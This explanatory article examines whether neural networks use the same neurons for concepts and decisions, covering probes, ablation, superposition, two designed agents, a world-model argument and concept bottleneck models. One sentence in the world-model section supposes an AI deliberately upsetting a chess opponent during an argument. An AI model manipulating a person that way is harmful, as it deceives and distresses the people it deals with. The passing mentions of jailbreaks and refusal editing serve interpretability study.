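# Whether decisions and concepts share neurons in neural networks

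## What counts as a concept, a decision and a shared neuron

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. It passes on the result, a single number called its activity. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to what the trainer wants.

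A trained network represents what is in its input, such as a leopard in a photograph, an occupied square on a game board or a request for help with a crime. It also selects an output, such as a label, a move or a refusal. We can ask whether the same neurons do both jobs in an existing network, and anyone building a new one can let the two jobs share neurons or keep them apart. Sharing matters because changing how a network does one job could have side effects on the other. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless requests would like to change the refusals without changing whatever the network represents about harm.

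A *concept* is a property of the input or situation that the network represents, such as "harmful request" or "this square is occupied". A *decision* is the internal variable that selects among the possible outputs, such as "refuse" or "move left". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for a network to represent a concept. Some part of the network must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering that part must change how the concept contributes to the network's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary sums without it.

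Concepts and decisions are hard to distinguish in a plain image classifier. Its last layer has one neuron per class, and the class with the highest activity is the answer, so "leopard" names both what the picture shows and what the network outputs. The two differ only when the network makes a mistake. Other tasks are designed to separate them. If a user gives a language model a factual statement and instructs it to answer wrongly, the truth of the statement is a concept and the word "True" or "False" is the decision, and the two disagree whenever the model follows the instruction. Some variables could count as either. "This request deserves a refusal" is both a judgement about the input and the last step before the output, so researchers who study it have to state which they mean.

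### Neurons, directions and effects

People who ask whether a concept and a decision are "shared" may have any of three things in mind:

- whether the same neurons respond to both;
- whether the same *direction* carries both, a direction being a weighted combination of many neurons that carries one variable;
- whether changing one variable changes the other.

The answers can differ, as an example with two neurons shows. Let c be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let d be +1 for a refusal and −1 for an answer. Suppose the neurons' activities are n1 = c + d and n2 = c − d.

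| Request and response | c | d | n1 | n2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful, answered | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless, refused | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless, answered | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

If c is the concept of harm and d is the decision to refuse, two neurons could have activations n1 = c + d and n2 = c − d. Both neurons respond to both variables, so counting shared neurons gives complete overlap. But each variable can be recovered separately, because n1 + n2 = 2c and n1 − n2 = 2d. The direction for harm is (1, 1) and the direction for refusal is (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the directions are at right angles and have no overlap.

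The difference matters when someone intervenes on the network, for example by removing a neuron or a direction (*ablation*). Setting n1 to zero reduces the readings of both harm and refusal to zero whenever c and d have the same sign. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead gives n1 = d and n2 = −d, so the network loses harm but keeps refusal intact. An experimenter who ablated one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the two variables are inseparable.

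Even if two variables have orthogonal directions in one layer, later layers can mix them again because those layers are nonlinear. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pairs of orthogonal directions and found that removing one changed how strongly the network represented the other, and vice versa. The paper therefore defines a stricter property, *representational independence*, which holds when removing either direction leaves the other as strongly represented as before across a chosen set of layers.

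Another test of independence is to apply two changes in both orders, which should give nearly the same result if the changes do not interfere. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, did this at two layers with two directions it labels "style" and "polarity". The order made a difference of 0.719 on the paper's measure, against a mean of 0.915 for 100 random pairs of directions. The paper interprets this as consistent with separate pathways. The evidence is fairly weak, since 0.719 is at the 8th percentile, and order therefore made as little difference or less for about eight of the random pairs.

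A decision can also depend on a concept without sharing any neurons with it. If neurons in an early layer represented harm and different neurons in a late layer represented refusal, the two would not overlap, yet silencing the early neurons would end refusals. That dependence is desirable. Problems arise when changing the decision distorts the concept, or when editing a concept disturbs unrelated decisions.

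### Why a test needs all four combinations

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. Then c = d on every input, so only the top and bottom rows of the table occur. Neuron n2 stays at zero and looks irrelevant. Neuron n1 takes the values 2 and −2 and tracks both harm and refusal perfectly. No classifier trained on such data can tell harm from refusal, and more data of the same kind will not help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the available texts, a method may recover something real that is neither sentiment nor topic taken separately.

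The remedy is a two-by-two design, with harmful and harmless requests, each both refused and answered. An experimenter can then measure the effect of the concept with the decision held fixed, and the reverse. Writing a(·,·) for a neuron's average activity in one cell:

concept effect = ½ [a(harmful, refused) − a(harmless, refused) + a(harmful, answered) − a(harmless, answered)]

decision effect = ½ [a(harmful, refused) − a(harmful, answered) + a(harmless, refused) − a(harmless, answered)]

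For n1, both effects are 2. For n2, the concept effect is 2 and the decision effect is −2. A *concept neuron* has a sizeable concept effect and a decision effect near zero, and a *decision neuron* has the reverse. Neurons like n1 and n2 show *mixed selectivity*, a term neuroscientists use for the same pattern in animals. A neuron may also be active for only one of the four combinations of concept and decision, such as harmful requests that the model refuses. Its two effects are equal, but neither describes it well, so one has to look at all four averages.

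The off-diagonal cells are hard to fill without introducing another variable. Harmful requests that a model answers are often jailbreaks, prompts written to get round its training, and harmless requests that it refuses often contain alarming words. Odd phrasing, for example, can then be mistaken for harm or refusal. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) illustrates how much care matching takes in the simpler setting of a code model and constructs such as the Python "for" loop. One set of prompts contains the construct, with names, nesting and length drawn at the rates found in real code. A matched set contains the same word outside its grammatical role, for instance inside a comment. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activation on the two sets, divided by its usual spread on ordinary code. Wilam then draws all the prompts a second time to measure how much the scores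 vary by chance.

### Readable information and used information

The most common tool for finding a variable in a network is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the variable from the network's activity. A linear probe learns one weight per neuron and adds up the weighted activities, so its weights also define a direction. High accuracy shows that the information is there in readable form, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives three reasons for this. The probe may have picked up a correlate of the variable (for example, word frequency correlates with part of speech). Later layers may not use the information. A sufficiently flexible probe can also reach high accuracy by fitting noise, even when the activity contains no such information.

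Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read from a small network and what affects its answer. They trained a vision transformer to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid, until it made no errors. The network cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of activities for each patch, plus one for a summary slot called the CLS token. They trained probes to read the count from each list. They also copied activities from a run on one image into a run on another, a technique called *activation patching*, and checked whether the answer changed.

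In one model that counted objects in images, probe accuracy did not show where the count affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only poorly from patches that contained an object, but copying one object's activities from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes exceeded 90% accuracy on those same patches, but copying them had no effect on the answer. The CLS token held a readable count by the middle layers but affected the answer only in the last ones. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

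In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for the truth of statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They split the activity of one layer into 16,384 *features* using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False margin is to each. The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common.

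Ablating features from both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and on 27% with 54. Equal numbers of features from the probe's list alone flipped about 6%, and random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the ordering looks solid but the size of the gap is less certain. Ablating the shared features changed the model's decisions but did not make it honest. Of the 90 answers that changed among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False".

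*Steering*, the counterpart of ablation, adds a direction to the activity. If adding a direction produces the behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it under the tested conditions, whereas if removing the direction abolishes the behaviour, it is necessary. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, steering along two directions shifted the model's moral judgements, but ablating them at one layer had almost no selective effect. The paper suggests that the network holds the same information in several places, so losing one copy has little effect. A failed ablation is therefore poor evidence that a direction plays no part. A successful one can also mislead, because a large enough cut will damage any behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that every output was still a valid "True" or "False".

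Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by the evidence behind them, using refusal as an example. A good probe supports the claim that refusal can be read from a layer, and an intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal on the tested prompts. Neither shows that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

### Counting shared neurons

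To count shared neurons, researchers first have to decide which neurons belong to each variable, and they use a *selectivity score* to do so. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) defines one such score. For each neuron and each concept, it computes the mutual information, a measure of how much the neuron's activity reveals about whether the concept applies. It then takes p, the fraction of all neurons whose mutual information with that concept is at least as high, and calls −log p the *surprisal*. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals over all concepts on the list. A value of 1 would mean that the neuron stands out for that concept and no other on the list.

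The score was applied to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, using hospital data with diagnostic codes as the concepts. Most neurons were not selective for any particular concept. The best candidate, a neuron in the last layer, scored 0.73 for congenital malformations. Only two of the four prediction tasks produced a statistically significant result. A short list of concepts inflates the score, and a neuron that responds strongly to an unlisted concept can still look pure.

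With scores in hand, the usual step is to take the top neurons for each variable and compare the two sets. Take a network of 10,000 neurons, with 1,000 selected for a concept, 1,000 for a decision and 300 in both. A random set of 1,000 contains a tenth of all neurons, so by chance it would catch about a tenth of the other set:

expected overlap = 1,000 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 100

The observed overlap of 300 neurons is three times the 100 expected by chance. The *Jaccard index* is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Here it is 300 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 300) = 300 / 1,700 = 0.176, compared with 100 / 1,900 = 0.053 at the chance level.

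How to describe this result is partly a matter of taste. Random draws would share about 100 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so an overlap of 300 is far more than chance would explain. But 70% of each set lies outside the other, so it would be just as fair to report that the two variables use mostly different neurons. The contrast is greater for Tiwari and colleagues' features, where two lists of 200 share 22. That is nine times the 2.44 expected by chance, but only 11% of either list.

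The chance figure depends on the assumption that any neuron could have landed in either set. If both sets come from the same half of the network, the expected overlap rises to 1,000 × 1,000 / 5,000 = 200, and an overlap of 300 is less striking. Neurons that are very active on all inputs can also raise the expected overlap, because they may get into every set. A fair comparison uses random sets with the same spread over layers and similar activity.

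Even two measurements of the same concept will not select identical neurons, because the prompts differ. The overlap between a concept and a decision therefore has a ceiling below 100%. Wilam takes the top 5% of neurons for each construct, where two random sets would share about 5% of their members, and uses the overlap between his two independent draws for the same construct as the most that any comparison could reach. If two measurements of a concept share only half their neurons, a 30% overlap between that concept and a decision is 60% of the maximum.

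### Why shared neurons are likely by default

A network may need to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition* is the idea that it does so by giving them overlapping directions, and the standard first statement of it is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). This works as long as each concept is rarely present. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). When only the second concept is present, the reading for the first is −½, and a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes this error. Errors remain only when concepts occur together. If two do, each reads at half strength. If each concept is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then a concept that is present occurs with another about 2% of the time. The two neurons can therefore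 represent a third concept with few errors, but no concept has a neuron to itself.

Neurons can mix variables even when there are enough neurons for each variable to have its own. In the example with n1 and n2, two neurons mixed two variables, which is possible because a rotated pair of axes holds the same information as the original pair. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument and adds that nonlinear functions, which act on each neuron separately, push training towards aligning variables with neurons, but not strongly enough to remove all the mixing.

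Some overlap between concept neurons and decision neurons is therefore to be expected. It becomes informative when it is clearly larger or smaller than the overlap between two unrelated variables in the same network. Superposition does not guarantee overlap, however. It causes the least interference when variables are rarely active, and a decision such as "refuse or answer" arises on every request, so it might share fewer neurons with other variables than most concepts do.

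*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats it as established that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature, a property called *polysemanticity*, and that neurons are not a natural unit for dividing a network into parts. Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that one late neuron of the image classifier ResNet50 was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars, and another for both hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. Freiesleben reviews the case for single-concept neurons and judges it very weak, because the proposed units often respond only loosely to their supposed concept and do not play its functional role.

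In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed 481 people nine images that strongly activate a unit and asked which of two new images belonged with them. People did better when the unit was a learned direction than when it was a single neuron, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) also found later neurons in an image network more mixed than earlier ones. This suggests that neurons dedicated to a single decision are less likely to be found near the output of such a network.

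Some neurons, however, respond mainly to one concept. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same inputs through independently trained models and looked for *Rosetta neurons*, which are pairs of neurons, one in each model, that are each other's closest match. Across language models with roughly 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of matches grew as the neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At those rates, a network with 50 times the neurons has only about 7 to 15 times the matches, so the share of neurons that match falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was. The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest still responded to a mix of concepts. One matched neuron, in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, distinguished JavaScript functions from other code almost perfectly.

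Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as the result of dividing a limited number of neurons among features. They rank the features by importance, with the r-th feature worth r^(−β) for some β above 1, and use s_r to measure how far feature r dominates its best neuron. In their model, the network maximises the sum of r^(−β) × log(1 + s_r), while the total of all s_r cannot exceed a constant times the number of neurons N. Because of the logarithm, isolating a feature further adds less the more isolated it already is. In the solution, only the most important features, up to a cutoff rank, get any isolation, and that rank grows as N^(1/β). With β = 2, four times the neurons give twice as many isolated features. The model is idealised, and Dravid and colleagues present their purity measures as relative trends based on proxies.

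The proxies may be unreliable. For language models, the measure is whether a neuron's outgoing weights strongly promote a few words and have little effect on the rest. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses the same signature and notes that earlier work found such neurons clustered in the middle and late layers. But a neuron that promotes particular words may be closer to a decision neuron than to a concept neuron, and telling which would require a two-by-two design. Other scores tend to overstate mixing. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that, in a test set built on ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs behind a "polysemantic" verdict merely shared a word form. A neuron that responds to both the river and financial senses of "bank" may just be tracking the word.

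Neurons that serve several concepts can still allow those concepts to be controlled separately. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, selected neurons in the language model Qwen3.8-27B for abstract patterns such as the tipping point, and others for topics such as ecology. Very few neurons served only one pattern or topic. Yet silencing a pattern's set, about 4% of all neurons, made the model misname the pattern but still name the topic, and silencing a topic's set did the reverse. The evidence is a handful of demonstration texts, and Nordfors does not disclose how he selected the neurons. The separation is also less clean than the count of successes suggests, since in one counted success the model with its tipping-point neurons silenced gave the topic of a passage on collapsing ecosystems as "Ecological Nonsense".

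## Networks designed to learn concepts and choose actions together

Overlap is hard to measure in most trained networks, partly because nobody laid out their neurons on purpose. The designers of two small brain-inspired systems did, so we can say exactly which neurons represent the situation and which trigger the action. In one system the same 300 neurons do both, while in the other the choice of action happens outside the network.

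### An agent that runs from big things

Tamosiunaite, Kulvicius and Wörgötter (2021), in *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks*, built a simulated agent that sees a series of pictures. Each picture shows one circle, square or triangle, which may be big, medium or small, and yellow, magenta or cyan. Big shapes stand for danger, and the agent should "run" from them, though running is only a signal. The pictures also contain a hidden regularity, which is that yellow shapes on the left are usually big (246 out of 288 in the training set). The researchers compare this to a water hole where a yellow patch is reason enough to leave before the whole tiger comes into view.

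A convolutional network, which scans pictures for local patterns, supplies the visual features. The researchers trained it in advance and then froze it, and they use the activity of 4,416 neurons in its upper layers. The part that learns from the agent's world consists of pools of 300 neurons each:

- Layer 0 has three pools, Big 0, Yellow 0 and Left 0. The agent runs when the summed activity of Big 0 exceeds 20, out of a possible 300.
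- Layers 1 to 3 sharpen each of the three signals, until a pool is almost silent without its feature and almost fully active with it.
- Two "Yellow & Left" pools respond when both features are present.
- Big 3, the last of the sharpened "big" pools, receives input from Big 2 and from "Yellow & Left", and passes on the larger of the two.
- Feedback connections run from Big 3 back to the 4,416 visual neurons.

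The agent starts with a reflex, which is to run when a shape looms. Looming comes slightly after the shape appears, so the agent can learn to react to the earlier sign. With *u* for the input activities (ignoring very weak ones) and *w* for the weights into Big 0, the rule is:

w ← w + 80u, if the agent should have run and did not

w ← w − 34u, if the agent ran and should not have

Learning stops once the sight of a big shape triggers the run before the reflex does. The other pools use variants of *Hebbian learning*, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. The connections from "Yellow & Left" into Big 3 can also weaken when the input is active but Big 3 is not, so they survive only if yellow shapes on the left tend to be big.

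Suppose the trained agent sees a small yellow circle on the left:

1. The visual neurons respond, but Big 0 stays near zero and the agent does not run.
2. The yellow and left signals pass through the sharpening layers and activate "Yellow & Left".
3. "Yellow & Left" activates Big 3, even though Big 2 is quiet.
4. Big 3 sends feedback to the visual neurons, each of which takes the larger of its own activity and the feedback.
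5. The altered visual activity reaches Big 0, which crosses its threshold, and the agent runs.

Averaged over pictures, the feedback closely resembles the visual neurons' ordinary response to big shapes, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.36 for medium shapes and 0.08 for small ones. On single pictures the correlation for big shapes is only 0.45, so the feedback reproduces the typical response to a big shape rather than the response to any particular one.

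Tamosiunaite and colleagues tested the agent on 600 pictures of small and medium yellow shapes on the left. It failed to run on about 88% of them without feedback and 14% with feedback. With feedback, errors on 2,700 ordinary pictures rose by a couple of percentage points, to 2.2%. The 600 pictures are all exceptions to the rule, since the shapes are not big, but the researchers count running as correct because a partly hidden big thing would look the same.

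They also swapped yellow for magenta, which has no such regularity. The false association drove Big 3 strongly on 9.9% of magenta shapes on the left, averaged over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 29.7. That mean and standard deviation would result if 2 runs learned the false rule almost completely and the other 18 did not learn it at all. The learning rule is therefore good at rejecting coincidences, but its failures are probably severe.

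The sharpening layers mattered a lot. With "Yellow & Left" and the feedback connected straight to layer 0, the agent failed to run on 65% of the 600 pictures and made errors on 14% of the ordinary ones. A single sharpening layer cut the failures to run to 16%, and the other two layers mainly helped with ordinary pictures. So the pool that triggers the action was too noisy to serve as the concept for further inference, and the agent needed a cleaner copy elsewhere.

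| Neurons | What activates them | Part in running |
|---|---|---|
| Visual neurons (4,416) | All visual features, and feedback | Supply the input to Big 0 |
| Big 0 (300) | A big shape, or feedback | Trigger the run directly |
| Yellow & Left (two pools of 300) | A yellow shape on the left | Indirect, through Big 3 |
| Big 3 (300) | A big shape, or a yellow one on the left | Indirect, through feedback |

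The Big 0 pool serves both purposes. Before the feedback arrives, its activity follows the size of the shape. Afterwards, it is also active for a small yellow shape on the left, although the picture has not changed, so it now follows the decision instead of the visible size. A two-by-two test of size and decision on this agent would always have an empty cell. The agent cannot respond fully to a big shape and stay put, because strong activity in Big 0 is the decision to run.

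If the agent learned that big shapes were harmless, the rule above would reduce the weights into Big 0. Big 1, 2 and 3 get their size signal from Big 0, so they would lose it too. The agent would then become worse at recognising big shapes as it stopped fearing them. This is a prediction from the wiring rather than an experimental result.

The study does not show that training leads to shared neurons, because the designers connected the pools by hand. It is also weaker evidence for concepts arising from association alone than its title suggests. The frozen visual network had already learned from labelled pictures of all 27 combinations of size, shape and colour, and the researchers gave it an extra left/not-left output because the position signal was otherwise too weak. They regard these details as secondary, since another source of features could replace the network, but the concepts were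 partly formed before the agent began to learn.

### An agent that predicts each move before choosing

Grimaud, Longin and Herzig (2024), in *SNN-based online learning of concepts and action laws in an open world*, separate the choice of action from the concepts. Their agent lives in a room of 25 boxes and can step in eight directions, but a step into a wall fails. Each box has a few features, such as a wall, cold or a name, and is either OK or KO, where KO means it contains something unpleasant. The agent's memory is a *spiking neural network*, in which a neuron accumulates input until it reaches a threshold, sends a pulse and resets.

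The network has three groups of neurons. *Interface neurons* have fixed labels and stand for features of places ("OK", "north wall"), features of movements ("north-east", "diagonal") or failure. Above them, 100 *object neurons* learn combinations of place features, which can be as specific as "OK, box 12" or as general as "OK". The 400 *action neurons* each have three input compartments, for a starting situation, a movement and an outcome. One might store "from an OK place, a diagonal step, to an OK place".

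The network learns by moving connections. Every object neuron has exactly 40 incoming synapses, and every compartment of an action neuron has 30. When the agent observes a box, the object neurons that respond replace their synapses from inactive features with synapses from active ones. A neuron that responds in many different OK boxes gradually loses the features that vary and ends up with the general concept "OK". If the responding neurons cannot together reproduce everything in the box, the network rewires all 40 synapses of a long-idle neuron to the current box. This keeps specific concepts available but overwrites old ones that the agent rarely uses. Action neurons learn similarly after each step, with more rewiring if the agent mispredicted the outcome.

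None of this uses rewards. The learning rule treats OK and KO like any other feature, and the difference between them matters only when the agent chooses an action.

For example, the agent may be in box 12, which is OK. Its decision system, a separate program, first randomly chooses whether to explore or exploit what the agent knows. It then queries the network about each of the eight moves in turn. For north-east, the object neurons that recognise box 12 activate the first compartment of the action neurons, and the movement neurons for "north-east" and "diagonal" activate the second. The action neurons that match best fire first, and specific ones have priority over general ones. They send signals backwards to the object neurons for the outcome, which activate place features. If "OK" fires, the network has predicted that a north-east step leads to an OK box, and the strength of the match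 gives the confidence of that prediction.

The decision system sorts the moves into suitable (predicted OK), unsuitable (predicted KO or failure) and undecided. When exploiting, it picks the suitable move with the highest confidence. When exploring, it picks an undecided move or, if there are none, the move with the least confident prediction. After the step, the network learns from the outcome.

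Grimaud and colleagues ran 50 trials of 65,536 steps each with the door to a second room closed. They then tested predictions in both rooms. The figures are hit rates, the share of actual outcomes of each kind that the agent predicted:

| Outcome | First room | Second room, never entered |
|---|---|---|
| OK | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| KO | 96.9% | 84.2% |
| Failure | 91.1% | 59.6% |

The agent thus applied general rules in a room it had never visited, though it was much worse at predicting collisions with walls there. In another set of trials, the door opened after 2,048 steps. By the end, the hit rate for the names of boxes in the first room was 63.8%, compared with 84.5% when the door stayed shut. The rate for OK barely fell, so the forgetting was selective, as intended. The agent also revised a rule quickly when the researchers moved a sound from one row of boxes to another, even though the relevant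 steps in each direction made up less than 0.6% of the total.

These results show that the design works in a very small world, but not that it works better than one with shared neurons, because Grimaud and colleagues didn't compare it with any other system. They argue, fairly, that no existing method tackles the whole problem, but a comparison with a version of their own agent that had the choice built into the network would have been informative.

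Many neurons here have two uses, but the decision system, not these neurons, chooses the actions. The "OK" neuron is active when the agent stands in an OK box and also when a query predicts one. The "north-east" neuron is active whenever the decision system considers a north-east step, whether or not it chooses that step. It is active again when the agent moves north-east, because the actuators report the movement back to the network. At that point the neuron is registering a choice the decision system has already made, but someone who recorded it only then would find a perfect match with the decision and might call it a decision neuron.

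This separation would let a designer make the agent seek out cold boxes by changing the sorting rule, without altering any stored concept. The change would still affect later learning, because the agent would visit different boxes. Other designs make related separations. Concept bottleneck models base a classifier's decision on a layer of named concepts, and actor-critic agents separate choosing an action from estimating how good a situation is.

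### A decision unit on paper

In *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025) propose a much larger architecture with separate modules for perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning and adaptation, plus an "Action and Decision Execution Unit". This unit turns the other modules' results into a movement, a reply or a policy choice. It also adjusts execution to confidence and assesses the outcome, which goes back to perception.

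The paper describes a conceptual framework and a research roadmap. It lists diagrams and case studies among its contributions, but no experiment, so it offers no evidence that a separate decision unit helps. It is also unclear how much of the decision would happen in that unit. The reasoning engine already "evaluates alternatives, and creates action plans", and the execution unit then "selects goal-driven actions". If the reasoning engine ranks the options, the variable that settles the choice may be there, alongside the concepts, and the execution unit may only carry out the choice. The diagrams don't show which neurons do what. Finding out would require training a version of the network and measuring both effects in each module.

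### Would training separate them unaided?

In all three designs, the designers set the boundary by hand. Most large networks have no built-in boundary, but training may create one. Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that it will, at least in sufficiently capable systems. He expects them to develop a *world-model*, a store of concepts about the world, as a module separate from the parts that plan and act. He is interested in this for safety reasons, because people who could read and edit that module could direct an AI at a concept such as "human values" without understanding its plans. His argument has four main premises.

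**Good decisions need a model of the world.** Ruthenis relies on the Gooder Regulator Theorem, which applies to a system that has to compress its training data before it learns which situation it will face. To choose optimally later, the system has to keep all the information in the data that would affect the best choice. A self-driving car can discard what it has seen of planes overhead but should keep what it has learned about heavy clouds, because they signal rain and poor visibility.

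To predict or plan across domains, an AI has to pool its information, because events in one domain can affect another. For example, if an AI plays chess against someone and also argues with them, the argument may upset the opponent and make them play worse. The AI might even upset them on purpose. It could keep two unrelated models if neither activity affected the other. Ruthenis adds a theory from neuroscience that conscious thought occurs when the brain brings together information from separate compartments.

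A planner and many simpler habits of action must all use the same concepts. Ruthenis expects specialised systems that work together to develop a fixed format for the information they exchange, much as software components do.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that different learners find the same concepts because the world largely determines which summaries of it are efficient. If it is true, an AI's concepts should often be ones that people recognise.

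The theorem doesn't fully support the argument, because it concerns which information a system keeps and not where the system keeps it. A network could satisfy the theorem even if every neuron carried both concepts and decisions. The premise about formats comes closer to supporting the argument, but it assumes that the specialised systems are already distinct, which is part of what Ruthenis has to show. Pooling is the best of the four reasons to expect a single store of concepts, but that store could still share neurons with the planner.

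Ruthenis himself calls the evidence mixed. He cites ROME, a technique for editing facts in language models. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model talks about the tower as if it were there, but does not mention the tower when the conversation is about Rome. Similarly, an edit about cheese does not carry over to particular kinds of cheese. If the model had a unified store of facts, both edits should carry over. He considers three explanations: the world-model exists but researchers have not found it, it forms only in more capable systems, or there is no pressure to form one. He favours a mix of the first two. He may be right, but both explanations make the prediction hard to refute, because any failure to find a module can be blamed on a poor search or a model that is too weak.

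The published objections mostly concern whether people could use the concepts, not whether the module would exist. One commenter pointed out that the world can be divided up in many ways, for instance people by job or by ethnicity, and that training affects which divisions a network learns. Looking for a good goal inside a trained network might therefore fail, because the network may never have learned the right concept. The reply was that an AI would indeed learn only the abstractions it has a use for, and that "human values" may be a muddled case, but that other targets, such as willingness to accept correction, should be more definite. If they weren't, the natural abstraction hypothesis would have failed. Another commenter answered that even a strong version of the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural form, that the AI spends enough capacity to learn properly, and that people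 can understand, which probably include trees and dogs.

A more sympathetic commenter gave another reason to expect separation. An AI that could do science would have to keep several rival models of the world, compare them, and devise experiments to tell them apart. That would be difficult if the models were entangled with the rest of the system.

Ruthenis proposes discarding everything in an AI except its world-model and training a new decision-maker on top. He makes no prediction about neurons, but his proposal would work only if the concepts survived the removal of the old decision-making parts. That requires little overlap between concept neurons and decision neurons, or at least directions that allow removing one without damaging the other. He expects some exceptions. Knowledge such as "there may be something dangerous in the dark" may exist only as a habit of reacting with fear, so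 removing the habit would remove the knowledge. A small-scale version of the question arises in networks that play Othello, where the true state of the board is known at every move.

A rival argument predicts a gradual divide instead of a module. Training keeps a neuron's behaviour to the extent that it helps turn inputs into good outputs, and in a network without loops, influence runs only from input to output. Neurons near the input can respond to patterns in it but are many steps away from any output, while those near the output have the most direct influence on what the network does. One would therefore expect early neurons to recognise things in the input, late neurons to represent parts of the response, and neurons between them to link situations to responses. The boundary might be sharp in some places and blurred in others. For example, an early neuron that detects curves still has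 some effect on the output, but it is better described as a curve detector.

This is a theoretical deduction, published without a test. No software existed at the time to make the measurements needed to check it. The argument also assumes simplified types of neuron that real ones may only approximate, and it requires a network without loops. Both of the systems that were built have loops. Feedback in the agent of Tamosiunaite and colleagues lets Big 0 respond to the network's own inference, and signals in the network of Grimaud and colleagues travel both ways along the same connections. A language model has no loops while it computes one word, but each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

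The two arguments imply different patterns of overlap. If Ruthenis is right, the boundary should follow function, and concept neurons should stay largely free of decision effects at any depth. On the gradual view, the concept effect should shrink and the decision effect grow from layer to layer, with most of the shared neurons in the middle. The late influence of the summary slot in Huang and Chang's counting network fits the gradual view. The more mixed late neurons in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons* fit it less well, since on that view neurons near the output should specialise in responses.

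## Classifiers with a concept layer before the decision

The designer of an ordinary classifier can also fix the boundary between concepts and decision in advance. A *concept bottleneck model* has a layer with exactly one neuron per named concept, and the rest of the network computes the label from those neurons alone. The version that most researchers build on comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. For an input x, such as a photograph, the network computes:

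c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here g is a large image network and f is a small one, sometimes a single layer of weights. The training data must include the concepts as well as the label, which makes the data more expensive to collect.

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 yes/no concepts such as whether the wings are black. In the bird data, all birds of a species have the same concept values, whereas x-rays with the same grade can have different ones. The x-rays are therefore better for testing whether a neuron follows a concept or the label.

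### Three ways to train the two parts

In *joint* training, g and f learn together. If L_Y measures the error on the label and L_C the error on a concept, training minimises, summed over the examples:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts. When λ is near zero, nothing ties the neurons to their concepts, and the result is an ordinary network. In *sequential* training, g learns only to predict the concepts, and f is then trained on g's outputs, which amounts to using a very large λ. In *independent* training, g is trained the same way, but f is trained on the true concept values, so it receives g's imperfect outputs only when the finished model is used.

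| Training | X-ray grade, typical error (RMSE) | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept layer did not worsen predictions on the x-rays. On the birds, it raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other methods. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts the concepts and the label side by side from the same earlier layers. It had the lowest error rate on the birds (16.2%), but editing its concept outputs cannot change the label, because the label is not computed from them.

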